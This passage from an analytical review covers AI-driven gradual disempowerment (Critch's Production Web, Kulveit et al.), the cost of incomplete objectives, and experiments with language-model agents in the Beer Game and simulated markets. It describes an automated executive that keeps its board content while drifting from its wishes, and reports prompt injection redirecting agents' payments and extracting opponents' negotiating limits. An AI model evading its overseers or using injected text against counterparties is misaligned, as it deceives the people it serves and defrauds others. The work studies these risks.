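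People might still live on profits if they owned the automated firms. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would protect people's influence. They cite an argument by Millidge about the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The example supports only part of their case, because many aristocrats stayed rich for generations and their power passed to other humans.

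Law is the remaining channel. States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need has done much to make governments responsive. They compare a government funded by taxes on AI firms with "rentier states", which are funded by oil revenue and can be less attentive to their people. Taxing AI profits and sharing them out would therefore solve the problem of income but leave people dependent on a state that had little need of them. The comparison is reasonable but not conclusive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a change in the state's source of revenue.

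Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, is more pessimistic about the state. In Sahoo's simulation, safeguards such as a right to contest automated decisions delay an irreversible loss of human capacity from 15–20 years to 25–35 years, but do not prevent it. These timings depend on the equations Sahoo chose, so they illustrate the argument but don't test it.

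### Losing influence while getting richer

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people keep or even increase their wealth but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy as a whole is rich.

People could lose influence while getting richer. As a made-up example, suppose spending that serves people starts at 95 and grows by 3% a year, while spending between automated firms that never leads to a human purchase starts at 5 and grows by 20% a year.

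| Year | Spending that serves people | Spending between automated firms that serves no human purchase | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 10 | 128 | 31 | 80% |
| 20 | 172 | 192 | 47% |
| 30 | 231 | 1,187 | 16% |

After 20 years, human spending has risen by four fifths, and most people would probably call the period prosperous. But humans now account for less than half of all spending, so suppliers have more reason to build what the automated firms want. These numbers are not a forecast, since growth of 20% a year for decades would be extraordinary, but any lasting gap between the two growth rates would eventually produce the same pattern.

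Whether people also end up worse off depends on what the two groups compete for. Suppose both spend the same fraction of their money on electricity, at the same price, and the supply doubles in 20 years. People's share falls from 95% to 47%, so they get about as much electricity as at the start, despite having far more money. If the supply grows by only half, they get a quarter less. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of competition for land, energy and raw materials. Entertainment and other products of cheap computation might still become abundant.

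Spending in the right-hand column is harder to bring about than it looks, because nearly all of the huge amount that firms already buy from each other helps produce something a person will buy. When a mine sells ore to a steelworks that supplies a maker of coffee roasters, the payment belongs in the human column. So does the cost of a new data centre if its owners expect to earn money from it and spend that money later.

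Automated firms' spending could stop serving human purchases entirely only if several conditions held at once. The firms would have to supply each other with energy, materials and machines while paying people very little, because wages and rents become human spending. They would have to keep their profits instead of paying them to owners who spend them. They would also need some other goal, such as growth for its own sake, and courts and governments would have to let them keep their property. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems might effectively own themselves, which would meet the condition about profits. No economy today comes close to meeting all of these conditions.

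The early stages would be hard to recognise, because a firm that reinvests everything for its owners' eventual benefit places the same orders as one that will never pay them anything. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, and recording how much AI systems spend without human supervision. Investigators would still have to find out who could claim the profits.

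### The Production Web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story about how such firms could arise. It begins with software that recommends more profitable decisions to managers. The managers find that the software can direct staff without them, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities make deals with each other faster than human-run companies do. Together with robotic manufacturers, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced their remaining workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

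Each company aims, roughly, to produce as much as possible in its own industry. People get plenty of cheap goods. But the companies stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and auditors lose the records they relied on. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. Competition cases are hard to bring because they depend on showing harm to consumers, and prices are low. By the time people are certain something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until people can no longer survive.

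Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves and regulators demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules then grow faster, and the stricter countries either relax their rules or lose importance. In the fastest version, which starts with trading software for a digital currency, people lose control within a few years.

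The repetition illustrates what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends toward the same result no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and someone may wander off and catch up later, but the group still gets there. In the Production Web, competitive pressure has this effect. If regulators close one company, or engineers make its software behave better, a rival can do what that company would have done. Critch therefore wants people to reduce competitive pressure as well as build better AI systems.

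The four versions explain this claim but cannot prove it, since Critch wrote them all to end the same way. A later reviewer who greatly admired the essay objected that it assumes large parts of the economy always make the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can object to what a company does.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked in the discussion of the essay why the companies' shareholders do so badly. A company aligned with its shareholders, meaning one that does what they want, could automate everything, trade with other automated companies and grow as fast as any of them. It would then spend the proceeds on what its shareholders wanted, which presumably includes food and breathable air. Christiano argued that competition explains why companies produce a lot, but not what happens to the proceeds.

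Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. He imagined an automated chief executive that at first meets its board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer. The executive warns that its decisions will drift from the board's wishes, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every company's board would like the others to stop cutting back on meetings, but the boards fail to agree on this, and competition law may make agreement harder.

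Christiano still considered a system clearly misaligned if it keeps its board content from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants. He thought this was the kind of misalignment that alignment research is meant to prevent. Much therefore depends on the cost of the meetings. Companies can probably afford to keep checking an automated executive if a few people can do it in two days, but they will be tempted to skip a proper check that costs a large part of what the system cost to build.

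Critch also suggested that the parts of each society that push for production would cooperate with each other better than the societies themselves do. Christiano objected that an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese makers of the same product would lose money, so competition should eliminate the behaviour that Critch's argument needs. This seems to me the weakest point in the Production Web, because the competition that explains why boards might give up control of their companies doesn't explain why the companies would then work together against their owners.

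### Getting used to it

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how humans could lose control without such an alliance. Companies first use AI for emails and administrative work, then let it run projects, departments and finally supply chains too large for any person to manage. Because AI-run operations set the pace, companies need more AI to keep up. Each decision saves time or money and looks sensible when someone makes it, but people lose the skills needed to take over again. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the result to a power grid, which nobody can switch off without enormous harm.

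This is mainly an argument about reversibility. People depend completely on power grids and still decide what to use the electricity for, so dependence alone does not stop people from directing production. It does make it harder for them to regain that direction if they lose it, as with the supermarket manager who is allowed to switch off her ordering agent but in practice cannot. Hendrycks and colleagues offer no data or formal model for how quickly such skills disappear, and cases in which real supply systems stopped are better evidence on that.

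### What happens to wishes that the objective omits

AI agents can also neglect people's wishes while doing exactly what someone told them to do. The workshop example showed that a wish left out of a plan's objective has no effect on the plan. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves the stronger result that, under certain conditions, a system that optimizes an incomplete objective far enough makes the omitted things worse.

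Their model describes the world by a list of L attributes that a person cares about. Write s for the whole list of values.

- The person's satisfaction, U(s), rises when any attribute rises.
- Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, and raising any attribute raises C.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value, or floor.
- The machine's objective includes only J of the attributes, where J is less than L.

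If the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective and get a better score, so that state would not be final.

An attribute at its floor may do little harm if the floor is acceptable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a theorem that gives two conditions under which the harm has no limit. First, for every level of satisfaction u, the possible states with U(s) ≥ u must form a compact set, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. This tends to be true when people value each further improvement less, or when each one takes more resources. Second, the floor of an omitted attribute must be low enough. The machine then eventually pushes satisfaction below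 any given level, whichever attributes the objective leaves out and whatever method the machine uses.

For example, suppose a coffee company uses a buying agent. The company cares equally about low prices, fast delivery, flavour and support for small cooperatives, and judges how well it is doing by adding the four together. Improving any of them uses the same budget and staff time. Following an example in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, suppose each of the four values is at least zero and their squares add up to no more than 100. The agent's score depends only on price and speed.

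| | Low price and speed (each) | Flavour and support for cooperatives (each) | Agent's score | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| Part of the way | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the agent does what the company hoped, because the company had been paying too much and waiting too long. By the middle row of the table, it has reached the best possible balance. After that, its score rises by another 41% while the value to the company falls by 29%. A manager who looked only at the score would see steady improvement throughout, and a pilot project that ended at the middle row would be a complete success because the decline starts later.

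The result depends on several assumptions. Flavour has to compete with price and speed for the same resources. If the tastiest beans were also the cheapest and quickest to get, the agent would buy them anyway. The agent must have enough freedom to keep sacrificing flavour, and the company must leave the agent's objective unchanged. The claim of unlimited harm also requires that outcomes can become extremely bad, which is unrealistic for one coffee company because its worst outcome is bankruptcy. Customers would probably leave long before the flavour reached zero. NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), but its review also raised doubts about how well the results apply to current real-world systems.

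Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give two ways to avoid the harm. One is to stop the machine from changing anything outside its objective. If flavour and support for cooperatives must stay at their starting levels, any gain on price and speed is a real gain. A company could approximate this with guardrails, such as a minimum tasting score and a fixed share of purchases from cooperatives. But somebody has to think of each guardrail, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that protecting a large and partly unknown set of things is hard.

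The alternative is for people to keep changing the objective so that it includes whatever currently gives the most extra satisfaction for the resources it uses. In the coffee example, the objective should start with price and speed, because those are the neglected attributes at that point. Once the agent passes the middle row, flavour and support for cooperatives become the neglected attributes and should replace price and speed, even though nobody's tastes have changed.

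This works only if the machine does not sacrifice much of the omitted attributes for little gain, acts slowly enough for people to react, and does not hinder them from changing its objective. In the model, the safest policy is to immediately switch off a machine that would ruin the flavour for a tiny saving.

Markets provide some of this correction. Customers who dislike the new coffee buy another brand, and the company learns that it has forgotten about flavour. They can do this only while they have money and somewhere else to shop. Critch's board gives up another source of correction when it cancels its meetings. The mathematical result is therefore more worrying if the arguments that people will lose spending power and oversight are right.

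### Ownership, taxes and honest advisers

People who expect human influence to survive base much of their argument on ownership. Christiano argued that companies that spend something on human welfare would lose very little ground to companies that reinvest everything. He estimated that if one owner reinvests 95% of their income while everyone else reinvests 99%, that owner's share of the economy falls by about half as the economy grows 10,000-fold. (If all earn the same return, compounding gives a fall nearer a third.) Either way, the owner becomes thousands of times richer and can easily afford food. Critch agreed that supporting people costs little in the long run, but thought that a small advantage for companies that ignored human values could matter early on.

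I find Christiano's arithmetic a persuasive argument against the claim that competition alone would starve the owners. It assumes that they keep legal title to the companies, the AI systems obey them, and they share in the general growth. In the spending illustration, human spending grows by only 3% a year because people get almost nothing from the automated firms. Anyone who expects that outcome has to explain how people would lose their claim on the profits.

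But ownership protects only owners. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, considers it likely that AI will give some people what they want at the expense of resources they do not own or do not care about. The purchasing agent in the coffee example could satisfy every shareholder while impoverishing a river valley that none of them will visit. Share prices can also be a poor measure of what shareholders want, since a company can raise its share price by polluting the air its shareholders breathe.

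Taxes could extend the gains to people who own nothing. Suppose that in the spending illustration a government takes a tenth of what the automated firms would have spent and gives it to people. In year 30, people spend 349 instead of 231, and their share of spending is 25% instead of 16%. This ignores the tax's effect on how fast the firms grow, which would raise the share further. People's share would keep falling toward a tenth but could not go below it. For people to do half of all spending indefinitely, the tax would have to rise to about half. So a modest tax can make people much better off and still leave them with little influence over the economy.

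Kulveit and colleagues also propose such taxes, along with required human oversight of critical decisions. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs firms, the more they gain by evading it, and countries that don't adopt it may grow faster. This objection is strongest against a country acting alone and weaker if a few governments control most of the chips, data centres and customers that automated firms need, since those governments could agree on a common tax.

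Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion of Critch's essay, thought that honest AI advisers would make such agreements likely. He argued that if AI systems do roughly what their users want and do not lie to them, they will warn the leaders of the major powers about any path that would kill everyone, including the leaders themselves. Those leaders already regulate companies for much less serious reasons, and there are few enough of them to bargain with each other. Critch was less confident, and put the chance that competing societies would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out at 10% or more this century. Another participant pointed out that leaders might trust a system too much in one area because it had done well in others.

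Shulman's argument works for a catastrophe that leaders would want to avoid for their own sake, but relative disempowerment might not alarm them at all. An AI adviser could truthfully tell a president that the economy was growing, that voters were richer than ever and that his own position was secure. For the president to act, the adviser would have to raise the long-term loss of influence as a problem, and he would have to care about people who had less and less to offer him.

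Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose AI delegates that would represent ordinary people and could keep up with the AI systems of companies and governments. These delegates would be effective only if the people they represented had some power. A coffee farmer in Ethiopia probably owns no shares in the companies that would profit from automation, and he cannot vote in the countries that could tax them. He has some influence now because roasters need his beans. If roasters stopped needing his beans, a delegate could still describe his wishes perfectly but would have nothing to bargain with.

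## Experiments: AI agents running a simulated supply chain

Researchers need experiments to find out whether AI agents could run even a small supply chain well. In a simulation, mistakes do no real harm and researchers can rerun the same weeks repeatedly. Many use the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s that business schools still use to teach supply chain management.

### The Beer Game

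Four players each run one tier, or stage, of the supply chain: the retailer, the wholesaler, the distributor or the factory. Every week, each player ships what it can to the tier below and decides how many cases of beer to order from the tier above, which is "upstream", or further from the customer. The factory orders from its own production line.

The rules make this hard. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents a version of the beer game in which an order takes one week to reach the supplier and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs 0.50 a week, and a case owed but not delivered costs 1.00. The players want the lowest total cost for the whole chain, but they can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. In the traditional game, customers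 buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that.

That single change makes the retailer run short and order extra. The extra beer takes weeks to arrive, so the retailer orders even more, forgetting what is already on its way. The wholesaler sees only a surge in orders and reacts in the same way on a larger scale. When all the beer finally arrives, everyone has too much and orders collapse. Swings in order size grow as orders pass upstream, which is called the bullwhip effect. Executives at Procter & Gamble coined the name after noticing that parents bought Pampers nappies at a fairly steady rate, while retailers' orders varied a lot and wholesalers' orders varied even more.

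Careful players can cause a bullwhip too. Companies often order in large batches, stock up during price promotions, or ask for more than they need when they expect a shortage. Forecasting can cause it even without these habits.

### How forecasting makes orders swing

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) studied the effect of a common ordering rule in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*. Under this rule, a shop estimates weekly demand by averaging its last p weeks of sales, and aims to have L weeks' worth of beer in stock or on order. Each week it orders what it just sold, plus or minus any change in that target.

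Suppose p = 5 and L = 2, and the shop has sold 100 cases a week for months. It then sells 110 in one week and goes back to 100. The busy week raises the average by 2 and the target by 4, so the shop orders 114. Five weeks later the busy week drops out of the average, the target falls by 4, and the shop orders 96. Customers bought 10 extra cases once, but the supplier received one order 14 cases above the usual 100 and a later one 4 below it.

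If sales in different weeks are independent, the variance of the shop's orders (the average squared distance from their mean) is larger than the variance of its sales by a factor of at least

1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

Here the factor is 2.12. The busy week gives the same result, because 14² + 4² is 2.12 times 10². A longer average reduces the factor (to 1.48 with p = 10), and a longer lead time increases it (to 3.88 with L = 4 and p = 5). The factor is a lower bound because shops that also adjust their safety stock add further variation. L is one more than the usual lead time, so L = 2 means an order placed at the end of one week arrives after one full week has passed.

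Simchi-Levi's *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information* extends the formula to longer chains. If each tier sees only the orders from the tier below, the factors multiply, and over four tiers the variance grows by a factor of at least 2.12⁴, or about 20. (Following the busy week through all four tiers gives about 38.) If every tier uses the retailer's forecast of customer demand, the four values of L add up to 8 instead, and the formula gives 9.3. Sharing demand therefore removes much of the bullwhip, but some remains because the beer still takes time to arrive.

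The calculation assumes that a shop can return surplus beer for free, although simulations suggest this makes little difference. It also assumes that the shop updates its target. *The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter by Chen, Drezner and colleagues on the same work, points out that a shop with a fixed target orders exactly what it sold and causes no bullwhip. A very simple program can therefore produce steady orders, though it will hold the wrong amount of stock if demand really changes.

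### Agents against students

Long and colleagues replaced all four players with agents built on the same language model. Each week, an agent reads a short description of its stock, its unfilled orders and the latest order from the tier below, and replies with the number of units to order. The researchers repeated each set-up 30 times and compared the average cost over a 20-week game with that of more than 100 Georgia Tech students in 12 cohorts.

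| | Without help | With customer demand shared and a spending cap |
|---|---|---|
| Student teams (average) | 3,207 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 2,080 | 1,063 |
| Qwen (small model) | 728 | 652 |

The lowest cost, 652, was 80% below the students' average. The newer models did much better than GPT-4o mini, an older model whose costs were more than twice the students'.

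Telling every agent what customers had bought that week reduced costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. A five-week history with an analysis of how much demand varied helped GPT-4o mini greatly, but the newer models did worse with it than with the current week's demand alone. Information about stock often made the agents' bullwhip worse, but people seem to react differently. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes an experiment by Croson and Donohue in which sharing stock information reduced the bullwhip among human players but did not eliminate it. A company that gives an agent the same screens its planners used may therefore get worse decisions.

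The 80% figure overstates the agents' advantage, because a few teams with very high costs raise the students' average. The paper's appendix shows that the "cohorts" are 12 teams from two classes. Long and colleagues exclude one team with a cost of 208,920, which favors the students. The other 11 teams' costs range from 696 to 8,785, with a median of 1,735. Compared with the median team, the best agents save 62%, and GPT-5 mini without help does worse. The best student team did nearly as well as the best agents.

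Long and colleagues compare their agents only with each other and with students. Students may be reasonable stand-ins for managers, since earlier studies of the Beer Game found similar results for both. But a comparison with a standard ordering program would be more useful, because many companies already use software to propose orders.

The paper is also unclear about which model did best. The main text names Qwen-3 4B, but the detailed results for the 20-week game list Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, which is older and smaller. Both are among the smallest models in the study, which fits poorly with the paper's main advice that companies choose a model that reasons well.

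The effects of wording are more worrying for anyone who wants to control such agents. Long and colleagues changed the instruction from minimising total costs to minimising a weighted average of holding and backlog costs, which means almost the same thing in this game. Costs fell by 44% for GPT-4o mini. In the main text they call the effect on advanced models negligible, but in the appendix costs rose by 22% for GPT-5 mini and by 70% for the Qwen model. If a harmless rewording can change costs this much, a manager who states the right objective still can't be sure how the agent will pursue it.

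### The same game with different results

The averages do not show how much the results varied. Long and colleagues ran each model 30 times through a 25-week game with the same customers, starting stock and instructions.

| | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
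| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

The paper's text gives the range as 26% to 45%, which leaves out Llama. The runs differ because language models choose their words partly at random. A real company would have only one run, so a firm that picked GPT-5 mini for its average cost might pay more than twice that average. A successful pilot would not rule this out, since it is also a single run.

Long and colleagues call the underlying pattern agent bullwhip. To measure it, they take one tier in one week, such as the factory in week 15, and calculate the variance of its orders across all 30 runs. Agent bullwhip occurs when this variance grows from one tier to the next upstream, or from one week to the next. It describes differences between runs, unlike the ordinary bullwhip effect, which describes how much orders change from week to week within one run.

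With Qwen-3 4B, the variance between runs grew both up the supply chain and over time. By week 15, the retailer's orders were almost the same in every run, while the distributor's and the factory's varied widely, so someone watching only the retailer would have noticed very little. The agents became less consistent as the game went on because an odd order in an early week changed the stock and backlog that later decisions depended on.

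To test whether customer demand was causing this, Long and colleagues ran the game with demand fixed at 4 cases every week. The orders still spread apart, more so upstream and in later weeks. Since demand never changed, the agents were creating the disturbance themselves, and better demand forecasts would not have prevented it.

A simplified mathematical model shows how small errors could build up. Suppose each agent sets a target for its stock every week and gets it wrong by a random amount with variance σ². If the target is one case too high this week, the agent orders one case too many now and one too few next week, when it corrects the mistake. The variance of the retailer's orders is therefore 2σ². Each further tier multiplies the variance it receives by at least Γ (gamma), a factor much like the 2.12 above, and adds an error of its own. At the fourth tier the variance is at least

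2σ²(1 + Γ + Γ² + Γ³).

If Γ is 2, this comes to 30σ², or 15 times the retailer's variance. If Γ were only 1, so that the tiers added errors without amplifying them, it would still be 8σ². Long and colleagues do not claim that language models follow this rule. In their real runs, errors in different weeks are probably related, which the mathematical model does not account for.

A common way to make a language model more reliable is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for every order, but the runs still differed from one another about as much as before. They conclude that the model has no stable rule for managing stock. It overreacts to backlogs and doesn't account for beer that is already on its way, and it makes the same mistakes however often they ask.

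That explains the high costs better than it explains why orders varied between runs, since a model that always made the same mistake would place the same bad orders every time. Voting would fail to steady the orders if the model were almost evenly split between very different quantities, because the winning quantity would still change from run to run. Whatever the reason, voting among 100 answers from one model worked less well than getting a second opinion from somebody who knew how to manage stock.

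### Training the agents and capping their spending

Long and colleagues then trained Qwen-3 4B on the game. The model played groups of games with invented customer demand. After each group, the training method compared the costs that followed each decision with the costs that followed the same tier's decision in the same week of the other games, and made the decisions with lower costs more likely. One model learned from all four tiers. After training, a separate copy ran each tier and saw only that tier's information.

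Long and colleagues also tried a guardrail that capped each agent's spending over the game at a fixed budget. The results are for 25 weeks and 30 runs. The costs with the cap are worked out from the percentages they report.

| Qwen-3 4B | Average cost | Highest cost | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without training or cap | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| With a spending cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
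| Trained on all four tiers together | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |
| Each tier trained separately | higher than without training | – | – |

Training on all four tiers produced the strongest result in the study. Even in their worst run, the trained agents had a lower cost than the best of the six student teams with usable results, which had a cost of 1,583 over 25 weeks. (Long and colleagues give the six teams' average as 6,739, but the costs they list average 6,239.) The agents trained on invented demand that varied randomly from week to week, so they had not simply memorised the test, in which demand doubles once and then stays the same.

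When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each tier on that tier's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. They take this to mean that agents have to learn from the costs of the whole system. But in the best version of the shared training, which produced the results in the table, they also scored each decision by its own tier's later costs. So the important difference seems to be that one model learned from every position in the chain. The separate models may also have had less training data, since each would train on only a quarter of the decisions if the number of games was the same.

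This matters because most real supply chains consist of independent firms. A coffee roaster, an exporter and a shipping line each keep their own records and have good reasons to hide their costs from each other. If each trained an agent on its own records, every firm could believe it was improving its purchasing while the whole chain became less stable. The firms could avoid this by merging, or by having one software company train a model for all of them on their combined records.

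The second option would be a less visible kind of centralisation than the one Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe. Each firm would still own its assets and place orders based on its own information, but it would decide those orders using a model that someone else had trained. A roaster that disliked the results could switch off its copy, but retraining the model on its own would risk the instability that the shared training was meant to prevent. These conclusions rest on one experiment with one small model, in which every tier faced the same costs, so they justify little more than having firms test such systems together before relying on them.

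The spending cap is much easier to adopt because it needs no training or shared records and works with models that a company can only rent. It cut the average cost by 22% and the highest cost by 45%, but adding it to the agents with shared training brought only a small further gain. The cap is also the clearest case in these experiments of people keeping some control, because a person can set, understand and change it without knowing how the model works.

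Long and colleagues set the cap at twice total customer demand, which they knew because they had written it into the game. Customers buy 184 cases in 25 weeks, so the cap allowed for about 368. A real company would have to guess future demand. If demand tripled, a cap based on the old level would block orders needed to meet it, but a cap high enough to allow for that increase would do less to limit an agent's excessive orders. Long and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the limit is difficult.

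The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, the cap reduces the small Qwen model's costs by only 3%, but that result is labeled as the older Qwen model's and comes from the 20-week game, where errors had less time to build up. In the same game, the cap reduced the other models' costs by 25% to 41%. A cap probably helps most where agents are least reliable.

### Letting the agents talk to each other

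Firms that refuse to share their records could still let their agents discuss each order. *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain* (Jannelli, Schöpf and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2026) tested this on a three-tier chain run by two of Google's Gemini 1.5 models. In the simplest set-up, each agent decided alone. In others, it could see information from its neighbour, use a forecasting or ordering formula, or negotiate the size of the order.

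Negotiation worked best, reducing the bullwhip effect by 66% with the larger model and 33% with the smaller one, compared with agents that shared information and used the formula but did not negotiate. It also led to lower costs than the forecasting formula alone. When the smaller model decided alone, without a formula, it did worse than a traditional rule that restocks whenever inventory falls below a fixed level. A larger model did not reliably do better than a smaller one.

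Each of the two agents started from the order size its formula recommended, and they could negotiate only between those two numbers. They exchanged messages three times and then named a final amount, usually the average of the two. A few lines of ordinary code could probably do much the same. The agents also had few conflicting interests, unlike a buyer and a seller bargaining over a price.

A bigger problem is that Jannelli and colleagues measured success in the bullwhip experiments only by how steady the orders were. With the costs they chose, their ordering formula gives the square root of twice the average demand, or about 4.5 units when customers want 10 in each period. A chain that followed the formula exactly would keep its orders steady but run out of stock. The separate cost experiments do penalise unmet demand, so the gains from negotiation there are more convincing.

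Jannelli and colleagues also set their models to give nearly the same answer every time, partly because repeated runs were expensive. Their 24 experiments, four of which used no language model, therefore provide little evidence about whether negotiation prevents agent bullwhip. The researchers conclude that people still need to be involved in supply chain decisions because the agents' outputs are not reliable enough and are hard to explain.

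An agent's attitude to risk can matter as much as whom it talks to. *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) ran a 24-week Beer Game with three kinds of agent. Risk-averse agents prioritized avoiding shortages, risk-seeking agents kept little stock, and risk-neutral agents balanced the costs of shortages and of holding stock. The risk-averse agents produced by far the worst bullwhip effect, especially at the factory, and the risk-neutral agents produced the mildest.

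This result is partly built in, since Wang and colleagues defined caution as ordering more than necessary. But companies could easily make the same mistake. A firm can sensibly tell its agent never to run out of stock, since customers want that too. When all four firms do so, the factory gets wild orders that none of them intended.

### Newer models and real supply chains

The models in these experiments are small or old by late 2026, and newer ones may well manage stock better. GPT-5 mini had 70% lower costs than GPT-4o mini in the same game, so results like these can go out of date quickly. Newer models would not necessarily be consistent, though, because GPT-5 mini's costs still varied by 45%. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 30-run test with the larger models of late 2026.

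Recent studies have used the game for other purposes. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) studies chains that mix agents that think only about their own position with agents that try to anticipate the others. Trumpler and colleagues use a ten-week version to demonstrate their autonomy score. That version is less than half as long as the game in which Long and colleagues measured agent bullwhip, so early errors have much less time to spread.

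The Beer Game tests only a small part of the work of running a supply chain. It has one product, one firm at each tier and no choice of supplier. The Chinese online retailer JD.com manages more than 10 million products across thousands of warehouses and distribution centres, according to *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025). A real firm with several suppliers can avoid one that behaves erratically, which no player in the Beer Game can do. Its staff might also notice an absurd order and cancel it, if they still check orders. But its agents would make many more decisions, and an error in one product could affect others that share the same lorries, warehouses and budget.

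## Experiments: AI agents that buy, sell and negotiate

Unlike the players in the Beer Game, who share a goal, each agent in a market works for a different person or firm, and a lower price for the buyer means less money for the seller. Agents could make markets cheaper to use, as some economists predict, but still choose poor deals for the people they work for. Researchers have tested how well agents buy, sell and negotiate in simulated markets and, more rarely, with real money and belongings.

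### Choosing a restaurant

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mostly at Microsoft, in which some agents shop for customers and others represent businesses. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or contractors. One customer wants crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent searches for restaurants, asks them questions, receives offers and pays without anyone checking its choice.

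The score for each purchase is the value to the customer of getting what she asked for, minus the price she pays. Bansal and colleagues set that value at twice the average price of the items, or zero if the restaurant lacks anything she asked for. If flautas cost $11 on average, a restaurant that has everything she wants and charges $10 scores 22 − 10 = 12. A restaurant that charges the same but lacks the live music she wants scores 0 − 10 = −10.

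Each experiment was run five times with models including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller open models. When the search tool gave agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, though the commercial models still beat a shopper who buys from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes without asking about anything else.

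When the search tool returned 100 restaurants instead of 3, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at a higher setting. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned.

The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, although in their mildest case, GPT-4.1 choosing a contractor, the rates were 60% and 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. Taking the first offer does no harm when the offers are equally good, but in a real market full of such agents, a restaurant would gain more by replying a second sooner than by cooking better food.

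Some businesses in the simulation cheated. They claimed awards they had not won, invented reviews, warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants or used prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the AI that reads it. Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this and GPT-4.1 most of it. With GPT-4o and two of the small open models, injected instructions often sent every payment to the cheating business. The attacks used fixed text, whereas a real fraudster would keep changing the wording until something worked.

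### Bargaining with good instructions or a better model

Agents can also differ in how well they negotiate. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for agents, which then competed in a tournament of about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, so differences in their results came from the instructions.

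Agents instructed to be friendly reached agreement more often than assertive agents, but got less from each deal. In the lease and job negotiations, where each side could concede on one issue in return for a gain on another, the friendly agents did better overall because fewer of their negotiations ended without a deal.

The agent that took the most value for itself did so partly by using prompt injection to get its opponents to reveal what they were prepared to offer. It then pushed back whenever they proposed anything worse. The other agents rated it among the most unpleasant 4% to deal with. The best all-round agent prepared at length before each negotiation and protected its notes from prompt injection. It reached agreement 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed. A user whose agent lacked this protection could have lost money without anyone reading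 the message that caused the loss.

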